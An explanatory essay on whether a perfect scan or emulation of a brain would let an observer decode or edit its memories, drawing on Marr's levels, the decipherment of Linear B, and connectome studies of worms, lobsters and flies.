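# Whether a perfect structural copy of a brain would let an observer understand or edit the mind it encodes

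## What would be copied, and what would count as understanding or editing it?

Whole brain emulation is a proposal to scan a brain in fine detail and build from the scan a computer model that behaves as the original did. Arguments about it often concern whether anyone could do it, or whether the model would be the same person. Another question is what an observer could do with the copy, even if it were perfect. Someone with a complete record of the tissue might be able to say what memories, beliefs and wants the brain held, and to change one of them on purpose. Or she might be like a person who has copied out, letter by letter, a book in a language she cannot read.

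Brains work largely through neurons, cells that receive and send electrical signals. Neurons affect each other at synapses, junctions where a signal usually releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to send its own signal. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to *Building Brains on a Computer*, a January 2026 essay from Asimov Press, and each neuron has thousands of synapses. Synapses differ in strength, which is how much a signal affects the receiving cell, and experience changes both the strengths and the connections. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Researchers have complete connectomes for a roundworm and for fruit flies, but not yet for any mammal.

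### The still copy and the running copy

A structural copy is a static file that holds a complete record of a brain's physical structure at a stated level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that storing a human brain imaged at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). A running copy is a simulation, built from a structural copy, that reproduces the brain's activity over time. Building one also requires rules for how each part responds to its neighbours, and something for the brain to sense and to move.

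Another name for a running copy is an emulation, and the word carries a condition. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, the roadmap from which Zanichelli and colleagues take their terms, state it formally. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t and I its input. The brain moves to its next state by some rule, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and produces an output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own state X, rule F and output function G simulates the brain if, from a matching start and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The inner workings have to match as well as the results. (Strictly, no model could meet this for a chaotic system, where tiny differences grow, and brains are probably chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard,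 on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.)

When Marta, now fifty, was six, her family had a brown terrier called Rufus, who once bit the postman. She still remembers him. Suppose somebody trains a language model on her diary, which never mentions Rufus. Zanichelli and colleagues use a similar case. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model would most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of her brain would draw on the physical trace that the real event left, or report that it found none.

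A model with as many neurons as a human brain is not necessarily a copy of one either. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer, but according to Asimov Press, they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell. The simulation therefore does not contain any person's memories.

### How much detail the copy records

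A bare connectome records which cells connect to which. Nearly all existing connectomes were made with electron microscopy, which shows the shapes of cells very well but reveals little about which transmitter a synapse uses, which receptors are on the receiving cell, or how ion channels (the pores that let electrical current into a cell) are distributed. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that these molecular features set the strength of synapses and the excitability of neurons. A copy could therefore include only the wiring, but a better one would add synaptic strengths, and a still better one would also add the molecular state of every cell.

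Sandberg and Bostrom use a finer scale of eleven levels, from large functional modules to quantum interactions. An informal poll at their 2007 workshop in Oxford put the level needed for emulation between the fourth and the sixth. The fourth level includes individual neurons that fire and the changing states of the synapses between them. The fifth adds ion channels and currents, and the sixth adds the concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules. Two participants thought emulators might have to include the arrangement of protein complexes, at least at first.

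For Rufus, the important question is at what level brains store memories. *What is memory?* (Poo, 2016) recounts that the German zoologist Richard Semon named the lasting physical change that holds a memory the engram more than a century ago, and that in 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that such memories sit in groups of cells whose connections have grown stronger because the cells were active together. Some version of Hebb's idea is still the majority view. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists, 70.5% of whom agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strength rather than molecular detail. The respondents did not agree on which features or which scale are critical, and fewer than one in ten of those invited took part. *Is plasticity of synapses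 the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) likewise describes the synaptic view as dominant and well supported but not conclusively shown.

We don't need to settle which level of detail is necessary here, because we can assume the observer's copy includes it, down to the positions of single molecules if necessary. Any trace of Rufus in the tissue is therefore also in the file.

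### Copying without understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap puts forward the hypothesis that one could build a running copy of a brain while understanding little of what it does. On their account, an emulator needs a database with all the necessary low-level information about the brain, and the local update rules that carry each part from one moment to the next. Knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and how it responds to signals is logically separate from knowing why it is organised that way. If the parts and the rules are right, the behaviour of the whole follows, whether or not anybody understands it. They give the example of coherent oscillations, rhythms in which many neurons fire together. If these rhythms bind the features of an object into one percept, a correct simulation of the neurons will produce them even if its builder has never heard of them.

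People who write emulators for old game consoles work in the same way. They have to know exactly what each processor instruction does, but do not need to know anything about the games.

A modeller needs much more understanding towards the top of the ladder, because the function of a whole brain region is far harder to state than the behaviour of a membrane. Low-level models need enormous quantities of simple information, such as the types and positions of molecules, while high-level models need a small amount of very complex information, such as the content of mental processes, which is Sandberg and Bostrom's example. The emulator works at a low enough level that nobody has to work out what Marta remembers.

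The claim that a brain could be emulated without a full understanding of how it works comes with two conditions. The first is scale separation, meaning that there must be some level below which finer detail stops mattering to what happens above, as the exact behaviour of currents in a chip stops mattering to its logic. Turbulent fluids have no such level, and if brains have none either, whole brain emulation is infeasible. The second is that emulators need some functional understanding to recognise which data are relevant and to test whether the model works. The claim seems hard to dispute in principle, since one can apply a rule correctly without grasping what follows from it. It is less certain in practice, because modellers who do not know what a mechanism is for may well leave out the part that matters, although a perfect copy would by definition leave nothing out.

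### Four things the observer might achieve

Suppose an observer has both copies of Marta's brain. "Understanding" the brain could mean several things, which are easy to confuse.

The observer might predict what Marta would do by running the copy. She plays it the sound of a question about childhood pets, and the simulated mouth produces a sentence about a terrier called Rufus. Two runs may differ, but only as much as Marta's own behavior might have varied, so the forecast is as good as the noise in her brain allows. But the observer has learned about Rufus as any dinner guest would, by hearing a sentence in a language she speaks.

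She might explain how the question led to the name, in an account much shorter than the simulation. She would pick out the steps that mattered from the many cellular events that did not.

Decoding is a different skill, that of inferring the content of a mental state from neural structure or activity. The content is what the state is about, such as the event remembered or the thing believed or wanted. Sometimes what is inferred is a stand-in for the content, such as the picture a person is looking at. An observer who could decode Marta's memory could point to a set of synapses or a burst of firing and say, without asking Marta or her copy, that it concerns a brown dog that bit a postman.

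She might also edit the mind, which means changing part of it as intended and leaving the rest as it was. For example, she might edit Marta's memories so that Rufus is black, or so that the episode with the postman no longer carries any fear. Marta would still know what a terrier is and still recognise her neighbours' dogs.

Succeeding at one of these does not obviously mean succeeding at the others. A good explanation of human recall would apply to everyone who ever had a pet, so it would contain nothing about Rufus. Someone with a long table matching patterns of Marta's brain activity to what she was saying at the time might decode a new pattern correctly without knowing how recall works. A surgeon who removes tissue may destroy a memory without knowing which one, which changes the mind but does not count as editing it.

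### What an explanation would have to contain

Explanation is the vaguest of the four, and neuroscientists have tried for half a century to say what it requires. David Marr, who worked on vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) that his field had learned much about the single neuron and "deceivingly little about the meaning of the circuits they compose". His remedy was to separate levels of description, at first four and later three.

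Marr illustrated his three levels of analysis with a cash register. The computational level describes what the machine computes and why. The register adds because addition is the only operation that fits what shoppers expect of a bill, including that the order of the goods makes no difference and that buying nothing costs nothing. The level of representation and algorithm describes how the register adds. It uses decimal digits, starts with the rightmost column and carries. The level of implementation describes the wheels or transistors. The levels constrain each other only loosely. For example, a child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register, with very different hardware.

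Marr thought that people who studied only the lowest level would never understand perception. In *Vision* (1982), he compared them to someone who tries to understand flight by studying only feathers, without knowing any aerodynamics.

A structural copy is a record at the level of implementation, and a running copy executes that record. For Marta's memory, a computational-level account would explain what recall achieves, perhaps recovering a whole event from a fragment, and why that is worth doing. A middle-level account would describe the form in which her brain represents events and the procedure by which a fragment brings back the rest. The tissue may fix the answers to both, but the observer still has to find them. Marr also noticed that any way of writing information down makes some facts easy to read off and others hard. For example, it is easier to see whether a number is a power of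 two in binary than in decimal. A structural copy makes it easy to look up which cells touch, but an observer would have to work out what Marta remembers, if that is possible at all.

Marr's scheme lists the kinds of description that belong in a full explanation, but it gives no test of whether an explanation has succeeded. In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) borrow a test from the physicist Richard Feynman, by which someone understands a physical theory if they can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. (Feynman credited the idea to Paul Dirac, in a passage that the blog page *Paul Dirac* (2015) reprints.) For example, an engineer can usually tell whether flow through a pipe will be smooth or turbulent from the pipe's width and the fluid's speed, density and viscosity, without solving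 the full equations of fluid flow.

Gao and Ganguli apply the test to a model much like the copy considered here, a predictive model of a circuit that is accurate down to the ion channels and the packets of transmitter inside each synapse. If running the model were the only way to predict behaviour, they would be "loath to say" that they understood how the behaviour arises. They want a hierarchy of simpler models, each of which predicts the main features of behaviour at its own level of detail, because moving between them shows which biological details matter. An observer would pass the test if she could predict, without a simulation, that the smell of wet fur will remind Marta of Rufus, or that losing a certain group of cells would make Marta forget his name but not his face.

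This seems to tie understanding to human limits, because a mind that could run the whole simulation in an instant might have little use for the shorter account. But the observer here is a human or a team of humans, for whom the shorter account makes a large difference.

In *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, Gurushankar and Grover (2021) consider both Marr's levels and Gao and Ganguli's benchmark too vague to use as measures, and they propose a stricter standard. To have reverse engineered a circuit, a person must have a description of it short enough to exclude a stored simulation of the whole. They must be able to use that description to find the smallest set of interventions that would change the circuit's behaviour to a chosen alternative. Gurushankar and Grover prove that for some classes of this problem, no single procedure can succeed on every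 system. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, by which no general method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. This worst-case result does not rule out success with a particular circuit, and they solve several small ones.

Their standard treats skill at editing as proof of an explanation. The two may well go together, but evidence should settle that, rather than the definition. A perfect running copy lets the observer make predictions, more or less by definition. Which of the other three does it also provide, and which require something the copy doesn't contain?

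## Is copying a brain like copying a book one cannot read?

Peter Hankins compared a scanned brain to an unread book in "Equivocating Uploads", a 2015 essay on his blog Conscious Entities. He thought that people who discuss mind uploading and mind reading often confuse information about the brain with information in the brain. Information about the brain describes the tissue, such as which cells touch and how big each synapse is. Information in the brain is the content that the tissue carries, such as Marta's memory that Rufus bit the postman. Scanners keep getting better at collecting facts about the tissue, so anyone who confuses those facts with the content will expect a good enough scanner to read minds.

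Set out in steps, his argument runs as follows.

1. Someone can have an exact plan of a book or a computer disk and not know what story it contains.
2. A brain scan is a plan of this kind. However fine the detail, it consists of information about the brain.
3. To know what a person remembers, believes or wants, an observer needs the information in the brain.
4. As with the book, having the plan does not by itself give anyone the content.
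5. So a perfect scan of a brain is not yet a reading of it.

Someone could surely own an exact plan of a book without knowing the story. It is doubtful that the same holds for brains, and the conclusion is also weaker than it may look. A Russian reader could read the whole story from an exact plan of a Russian novel. An English copyist couldn't, because he lacks a knowledge of Russian, which was never in the book. If brains are like books, the observer's file contains the information in Marta's brain, but the observer can't read it. "Not yet a reading" could then mean that the observer has work left to do, or that no amount of work on the file alone would be enough. Hankins's argument supports only the first, milder claim.

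### Running the copy without reading it

Hankins himself gives the optimist's answer, which is that a faithful enough copy must also contain the information. A copied book is of little use to someone who can't read it, but people can set up and run a simulated brain, and it will use the information even if nobody ever learns what that information was.

The optimist's argument seems right as a defence of emulation, for the reasons Sandberg and Bostrom gave. But a medieval monk who knew no Greek could have copied a Greek medical text accurately enough for a doctor to treat patients from it, and the monk would have learned no medicine. Similarly, the optimist has shown that a copied brain can work without anyone being able to read it, but the observer still doesn't know what it contains.

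Hankins also replies that every method of copying leaves some features out, so the copyist has to trust that she kept the relevant ones. If she is slightly wrong, she may end up with something that looks very like the original but has lost its content, such as a blank disk or a book filled with random patterns of ink. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build an emulation. An observer whose copy is perfect by assumption avoids it, but she still has to know which features matter.

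People who make books and disks put the information into a few regular features that are easy to read. Nobody designed the brain, so nothing guarantees that it uses a standard code or that the parts that carry information are clearly separated from the parts that don't. Hankins lists several possible carriers besides the wiring, including the many kinds of receptor and transmitter, hormones, astrocytes (non-neuronal brain cells that may influence neurons), and ephaptic coupling, in which one neuron's electrical field affects its neighbours without a synapse. Interference that flips a bit in a computer is a fault because the designers specified how the machine should work, but a similar event in a brain might be either a fault or part of its normal working. The state of the astrocytes might even matter in one region or person and not in another.

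For someone with a perfect copy, this becomes a search problem. The file contains whatever encodes Rufus, along with a huge amount of unrelated detail.

### Seeing the letters and decoding them

Six years earlier, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung (2009) had used the same image much more hopefully in *Reading the Book of Memory*. He suggested that if brains store memories in their connections, a connectome is like a book in which memories are written. A reader has to see the letters and decode their meaning. Electron microscopy would let people see the connectome, and Seung hoped computer analysis would decode it.

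Seung and Hankins agree that a scan copies a brain without decoding it, but they differ over how hard the decoding will be. Seung thinks that in favourable cases researchers could decode a brain from its wiring alone, provided they assume a rule relating a neuron's connections to what it does. But an observer couldn't learn this rule just by looking at the scan. Neuroscientists have proposed such rules largely because they had recorded neurons in living animals.

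Neither writer gives a real example of someone trying to read a text without a key. Archaeology has good examples, including two related scripts from ancient Crete, only one of which scholars can now read.

### Linear A and the limits of a good copy

Cretans used the script known as Linear A from roughly 1750 to 1450 BC, according to Chadwick's *The Decipherment of Linear B* (1958). The largest group of texts is about 150 clay tablets from a palace at Hagia Triada. Scholars have published accurate copies of them. The number of different signs suggests that each one represents a syllable, and numerals and small pictures of goods show that most of the tablets are accounts, mainly of farm produce. But nobody can read the tablets, and the University of Cambridge's *The Decipherment Process* adds that nobody knows what language they are in.

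Having more material might not be enough to make a copy of Marta's brain readable. Chadwick notes that codebreakers can in theory break any fixed code if they have enough messages, and the copy would supply far more material than all the tablets of Crete. However, codebreakers ordinarily know the language under the code. Scholars lack that advantage with Etruscan, a language of ancient Italy. They have a large collection of inscriptions and can say roughly how the words sounded, because the Etruscans wrote in a modified Greek alphabet. But they know of no closely related language, and when Chadwick wrote they still understood Etruscan only in an elementary way. Similarly, someone who knew exactly how each of Marta's neurons affected the next might be able to follow every signal but unable to say that any of them concerned a dog.

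### How Linear B became readable

Linear B is a later script adapted from Linear A. The archaeologist Arthur Evans began digging up Linear B tablets at Knossos, in Crete, in 1900, and for half a century nobody could read them either. Michael Ventris, an English architect, deciphered the script in 1952. He had no equivalent of the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same text in Egyptian and Greek. We can therefore tell which knowledge he and his predecessors got from the tablets and which they brought from elsewhere.

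Scholars of Linear B first had to decide what the signs were. Anyone who reads English knows that two handwritten versions of the letter "a" are the same letter, but someone who doesn't know the alphabet can't tell which differences matter. Chadwick says this made even copying difficult. The main edition of the Knossos tablets relied on Evans's faulty drawings. It sometimes confused different signs and sometimes treated variants of one sign as two. The American scholar Emmett Bennett sorted most of this out by patient comparison.

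Perfect photographs would have prevented the errors in drawing, but Bennett would still have had to work out which differences to ignore. Some tablets are red rather than grey because oxygen reached the clay when the palace burned, a difference that has no bearing on the text. But faint traces of signs that a scribe had rubbed out and replaced helped show which signs had similar sounds. People could also see writing where none existed. In 1930 the Swedish archaeologist Axel Persson read the name of the god Poseidon on the rim of a jar from a tomb at Asine, in mainland Greece. Ventris later examined the jar and concluded that the marks were not writing. This is Hankins's problem of relevant features on a small scale, and researchers were able to solve it, although scribes had at least made their signs for other people to read.

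Bennett listed just under ninety signs from the tablets. That is too many for an alphabet and far too few for a script like Chinese, which has a sign for each word, so the signs probably represented syllables. This inference relied on knowledge of other scripts as well as the count.

Scholars could also work out what a few words meant before they could pronounce any of them. Some tablets end with a word followed by a number equal to the sum of the entries above, so that word had to mean "total". Two other words often came after entries for women and had to mean "boys" and "girls", though at first nobody could tell which was which. Scholars could check the sums using the tablets alone, but to recognise the sign for a woman they had to know what a woman looks like.

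The most original work on the text itself was by Alice Kober, an American classicist, in the 1940s. She found groups of words that differed only in their endings, which suggested that the language changed word endings to mark grammar, as Latin does. The University of Cambridge account illustrates the next step with the Italian for "good", *buono* in the masculine and *buona* in the feminine. A syllabic script would write these as bu-o-no and bu-o-na, and their last signs would look different but share a consonant. Kober could therefore infer that two signs shared a consonant without knowing which one. When several words followed the same pattern of endings, she could similarly infer that certain signs shared a vowel. Judson's *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B* describes how she arranged ten signs in a grid, with a shared consonant along each row and a shared vowel down each column, without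 assigning a sound to any of them.

Ventris extended the grid with newly published tablets from Pylos, on the Greek mainland. By February 1952 it contained most of the common signs. Here is a corner of it, with the numbers scholars use for the signs.

| | Vowel I | Vowel II | Vowel V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consonant VI | 37 | 05 | 66 |
| Consonant VII | 41 | 12 | 31 |
| Consonant VIII | 30 | 52 | 06 |
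| Consonant IX | 73 | 15 | 80 |
| Consonant X | | 70 | |

With this grid Ventris knew that signs 30 and 52 began with the same consonant, but not that the consonant was "n". The grid was a good map of how the signs were related, but it fit more than one view of what the tablets were about. Ventris still expected the language to be something like Etruscan.

He then added a few outside facts and guesses. Sign 08 was probably "a", because it was common at the start of words, where a syllabic script most needs signs for plain vowels. Signs 06 and 37 looked like "na" and "ti" in a later script from Cyprus that scholars could already read. If 06 was "na", every sign in its row began with "n", and if 37 was "ti", every sign in its column ended in "i". Sign 30, where that row and column met, then had to be "ni".

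Ventris also guessed that some of the words Kober had studied were the names of Cretan towns, since place names often survive when a population changes its language. Amnisos, the harbour of Knossos, appears in Homer and would be spelled a-mi-ni-so in syllables. The word 08-73-30-12 fitted this spelling, which made 73 "mi" and 12 "so" and showed that the second column had the vowel "o". Another of the words, 70-52-12, now read something like ?o-no-so. This was surely Knossos, so 70 was "ko".

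The word for "total", 05-12, became to-so, which resembles the Greek for "so much". The words for "boy" and "girl" became ko-wo and ko-wa, close to forms specialists had reconstructed for early Greek. Ventris had introduced the Greek hypothesis to his colleagues as "a frivolous digression" and expected to disprove it. Within weeks he announced on BBC radio that the tablets were in Greek.

People had announced decipherments before. In 1931 a writer named Gordon translated some of the Knossos inventories as poems, after turning one tablet upside down. Another reader got the phrase "of the eggs the white" from the Phaistos Disk, a unique clay disk with stamped signs. An ingenious reader can find almost anything in a short text if the rules are loose enough, and anyone who claims to see Rufus in a set of synapses risks making the same mistake.

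The best check on Ventris's decipherment came from a tablet he had not used. In 1953 Carl Blegen, who was excavating Pylos, tried the new sound values on tablets from the previous year's dig. On one he read ti-ri-po-de, Greek for "two tripods", beside a drawing of a three-legged pot and the number 2. Further along, words containing the Greek for "four" and "three" stood beside pots with four and three handles, and a word meaning "without handles" stood beside a pot with none. Chadwick, who by then was working with Ventris, calls the odds against this happening by accident astronomical, which seems fair.

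The drawings of the pots and the name Amnisos were anchors, which are independently known links between a pattern and something outside it. In a brain, an anchor would link a neural pattern to a stimulus, a movement or a report, such as Marta saying that she is thinking of a dog.

Three sign values and the name of one harbour, Amnisos, were enough to start filling in the grid of Linear B signs because Kober and Ventris had already worked out so much of the script's internal structure. But the largest contribution from outside was the Greek language, with its known vocabulary and grammar. Had the tablets been in a lost language, Ventris might have found the names Amnisos and Knossos and then made no further progress.

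Even a good translation can leave a lot out. One Pylos tablet records fourteen women, slaves of the priestess, "on account of sacred gold". Chadwick points out that nobody knows which priestess this was, what the gold was, or why the women were her slaves. The scribe knew, and he expected his readers to know. A trace of Rufus in Marta's brain may likewise mean little without the rest of what she knows about dogs, postmen and her family. A copy of the whole brain would at least include that knowledge.

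### Where a brain differs from a book

Some of the differences make the observer's task harder. Kober could compare word endings because the scribes at Knossos and Pylos used a fixed stock of signs in much the same way and put small strokes between words. If Hankins is right that brains have no standard code, the observer may have no comparable signs to count. The synapses that hold Marta's memory of Rufus may also help to hold a thousand other memories, in an arrangement unique to her. Still, the code can't be completely random. When someone asks Marta about her childhood pets, other parts of her brain have to use the memory trace, and they couldn't do that unless it affected them in fairly dependable ways.

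Hankins also suggests, more radically, that it may be a mistake to think of information as recorded in the brain but distinct from the tissue. A novel is separable from its printing, since it remains the same novel in a new typeface. If memories are not separable from tissue in this way, the observer has no text to extract, only a complicated organ and the things it does. Hankins gives no particular evidence for this, but the book comparison can't rule it out, because the comparison only works if there is a text.

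A brain also differs from a book in a way that helps the observer. A book needs a reader who learned the language somewhere else, but Marta's brain contains both the trace of Rufus and whatever mechanism turns that trace into a recollection. It is like finding the Linear A tablets together with the scribe who wrote them. Someone with only the still copy would have to interpret the mechanism too, but it is also evidence about what the trace does. Nobody has such evidence for Linear A, whose readers died more than three thousand years ago.

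Unlike a tablet, a brain senses and acts through a body. Some nerves come from the eyes and others go to the muscles of the tongue, and an anatomist can tell which are which from their position. The observer therefore knows that one set of signals concerns light and another will move the mouth. She can reason inwards from these signals, but it is unclear how far, because the memory of a particular dog is probably a long way from both sets of nerves.

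Finally, an observer could question a running copy of a brain, which nobody can do with a tablet. Ventris had to wait for Blegen to dig up a picture of a tripod, but the observer could mention terriers to the copy and record which cells responded. Hankins objects that a brain which sends deliberate signals is only talking by a roundabout route, and that its contents remain as inaccessible as ever. He is right about a single exchange, but an observer who recorded the cells along with the answers could collect as many anchors as she liked.

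Hankins's conclusion survives these differences if it means only that someone who has scanned a brain has not yet read it. The comparison doesn't show that reading it is impossible, since scholars deciphered Linear B without a translation to work from. But we can't assume that enough study of a perfect copy would eventually succeed, because scholars have studied Etruscan for centuries and still don't fully understand it. Marta's brain would be harder to read than either, but the observer would have far more ways to find anchors. The still copy alone would give her only the anchors she could recognise from anatomy.

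## What have the complete wiring maps of a worm and a fly explained?

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimetre long, with 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues in Cambridge published a map of all these neurons and about 7,000 synapses between them. No other species had a complete map of an adult brain until 2024, when a consortium finished one for a fruit fly. Both brains are tiny next to Marta's, but their maps are the closest anyone has come to the observer's structural copy. Researchers have used both maps to work out what particular neurons do, and could check their answers in living animals.

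### Touch in the worm

A worm backs away from a light touch near its head and moves forwards after one near its tail. Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues (1985) explained both movements in *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans*, a year before the full map came out. They used electron micrographs to trace a pathway from six touch-sensing cells, through five pairs of interneurons (neurons that link other neurons), to 69 motor neurons, which drive the muscles. They then killed the precursors of chosen cells with a laser and watched what the resulting worms could no longer do.

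The sixth touch cell, PVM, shows why they needed the laser. According to the review *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans*, three of the other cells trigger the backward escape and two trigger the forward one. Worms escape without PVM, and it can't produce an escape by itself, even though it also responds to gentle touch on the rear of the body.

This is an explanation of the kind Gao and Ganguli asked for. It is short, and it lets someone predict without a simulation which cells a worm could lose and still back away. Chalfie and colleagues could not have found it without the wiring, which narrowed the search to a few candidates. But they also knew the input and the output, because they applied the touch themselves and could see the movement.

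### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

A harder test of the map is whether it predicts how signals travel between any two neurons. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) engineered worms whose neurons respond to one colour of light and glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron for up to half a second and recorded how the others responded. Using 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. They counted a pair as functionally connected if stimulating the first neuron reliably produced a response in the second, whatever route the signal took. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, met this strict standard.

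To find out what the anatomy predicted, the researchers ran a simulation. They took the number of synapses from the connectome, used data on which genes each neuron uses to determine whether each connection excites or inhibits, and based the timing on common assumptions. They then stimulated each simulated neuron in turn and let the signal spread along every available path.

Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to respond more strongly in the real worms. Over all the pairs, however, the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response every time (R² was below zero). Many neurons with a direct synapse between them showed no functional connection, while some pairs responded strongly although the simulation predicted almost no response.

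One possible reason for the poor fit was that a wiring map leaves the strengths and signs of the connections uncertain. For example, a sensory neuron called AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases a peptide. Randi and colleagues therefore used a computer to find the strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements, excluding only connections that were missing from the map. The fit improved but was still poor.

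Much of the remaining difficulty seems to come from signals that travel outside the synapses. Neurons also release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, yet when Randi and colleagues stimulated it, three other types of neuron responded strongly. The shortest wired routes from RID to those cells have two or three steps and rely on single contacts found in only one of four mapped worms. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID makes, and their responses were weaker or absent in mutant worms that cannot release peptides normally. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only through neuropeptides.

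The simulation may be partly at fault, since its assumptions about timing could be wrong. The worms were also immobilised, and the added genes had made the strain sluggish. But the silent synapses and the responses to RID do not depend on the simulation. Randi and colleagues also found that their measurements predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than the wiring did, so they had learned more about how the worm's brain behaves by stimulating its neurons than they could from its anatomy. Other modellers now check their simulations against these measurements. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, for example, stimulates its simulated neurons one by one and compares the results with the real ones.

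This would be a severe problem for an observer who had only the connectome of Marta's brain, because a connectome leaves out the peptides and their receptors. A copy detailed down to the molecule would include them, but the observer would still have to know that they mattered and how far each one spreads. Randi and colleagues point out that diffusing peptides may suit a very small animal and may be slower or weaker in a large mammalian brain.

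Davy Deng, a doctoral student trying to build a digital version of the worm's nervous system, argues in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that the repeated failure to emulate the worm shows that a wiring diagram doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. The failures alone don't quite prove this, because people might have the information and not know how to use it, but the case of RID supports him. Deng wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of whole worms as they behave. The observer's static copy would include the chemical signatures but not the recordings.

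### Different settings, the same rhythm

A correct list of synapses does not specify how strong each one is or how each cell behaves by itself. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how much these properties matter, using a circuit from the lobster's stomach whose wiring was already known. Three kinds of neuron in the circuit fire bursts in a fixed order, about every 1.5 seconds, in a pattern called the pyloric rhythm.

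Prinz and colleagues built a simplified model with three cells, one of each kind, and seven synapses. Four synapses could have any of five strengths and three could have any of six, ranging from no effect to enough to overwhelm the receiving cell. Two of the cells came in five versions and the third in six, each version with a different mixture of ion channels. They simulated all 5⁴ × 6³ × 5 × 5 × 6 = 20,250,000 possible circuits.

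They compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters. A model circuit passed if 15 features of its rhythm, such as the period and the length of each burst, all fell within the normal range for the real animals. Of all the circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) passed, including at least one from each of the 150 combinations of cells. Six of the seven synapses could take any strength on the scale, while the seventh had to be weak in nearly every case, as it is in real lobsters.

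Conversely, some circuits had identical synapses but very different rhythms because their cells had different ion channels. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* continued this work using 100 model circuits with different settings but similar output. Their rhythms tolerated changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own channels. This is a difficulty for connectomics because existing connectomes don't include ion channels.

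Biologists call a system degenerate when different arrangements of its parts do the same job. Structure can still reveal function in such a system. A full description of one circuit determines what rhythm it will produce, so an observer whose file included every setting could run the circuit and predict its rhythm. Inferring the circuit from the rhythm is harder, because hundreds of thousands of circuits fit.

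She couldn't look up the settings in a table of normal values, because animals with the same behaviour may not share them. Values that she had learned to interpret in one brain might mislead her in the next. The 452,516 successful circuits share a mechanism that explains the rhythm. Roughly, a pacemaker cell silences the other two cells, which then recover and fire one after the other. A list of settings for one circuit doesn't show this shared mechanism. According to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, researchers can distinguish circuits that look the same from outside by disturbing them, for instance by injecting current and measuring how the timing shifts. The observer could do this to a running copy.

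### The fly's map and its compass

The FlyWire map of 2024 records 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses from the brain of one female fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*. Computers traced the neurons through images of very thin slices, and people then corrected the mistakes, which took them 33 person-years according to the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*

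The neuroscientist Alex Gomez-Marin criticised connectomics in a 2021 article called "Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind". The title suggests that the field relies on promises and tries to get from circuits to behaviour without considering the mind. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, which presented the fly map, acknowledges that the value of neuron-by-neuron maps has been controversial, but attributes the doubts largely to the lack of any technology for making them. The researchers and their collaborators set out to show that the map is useful by using it. This is a fair reply to people who thought the project impossible, but it doesn't answer those who think a finished map would reveal nothing about minds. To answer them, we have to look at what people have done with the map.

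The fly's compass is one of the best examples in favour of wiring maps. The fly's brain contains a physical ring of neurons, and activity moves around the ring like a compass needle as the fly turns. The connections are arranged to move the activity this way, so Mineault uses the compass to illustrate the hope that wiring will reveal function directly.

Even so, a ring like this could track anything cyclical, such as the time of day. To know that this one tracks turning, a reader of the map has to trace its inputs back to their source cells and know that those cells respond to turning.

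### One equation for every neuron

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned the fly's wiring map into a computer simulation in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They used an earlier version of the map with 127,400 neurons. Most of the neurons missing from that version were light-sensing cells in the eyes, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*.

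In their model, each neuron i has a voltage v and a quantity g that represents its recent input. Two equations say how these change:

dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

Here V is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts. The first equation makes the voltage leak back towards rest over a time T of 20 milliseconds, unless input pushes it elsewhere. The second makes the effect of the input fade over a time τ of 5 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts the neuron fires, returns to −52 and can't respond again for 2.2 milliseconds. When neuron j fires, then after a short delay gᵢ jumps by an amount wⱼᵢ, where

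wⱼᵢ = (number of synapses from j to i) × (+1 or −1) × W.

The sign is +1 if neuron j excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them. W, the effect of a single synapse, is 0.275 millivolts. With these values, a resting neuron fires only if signals arrive together through about 160 excitatory synapses.

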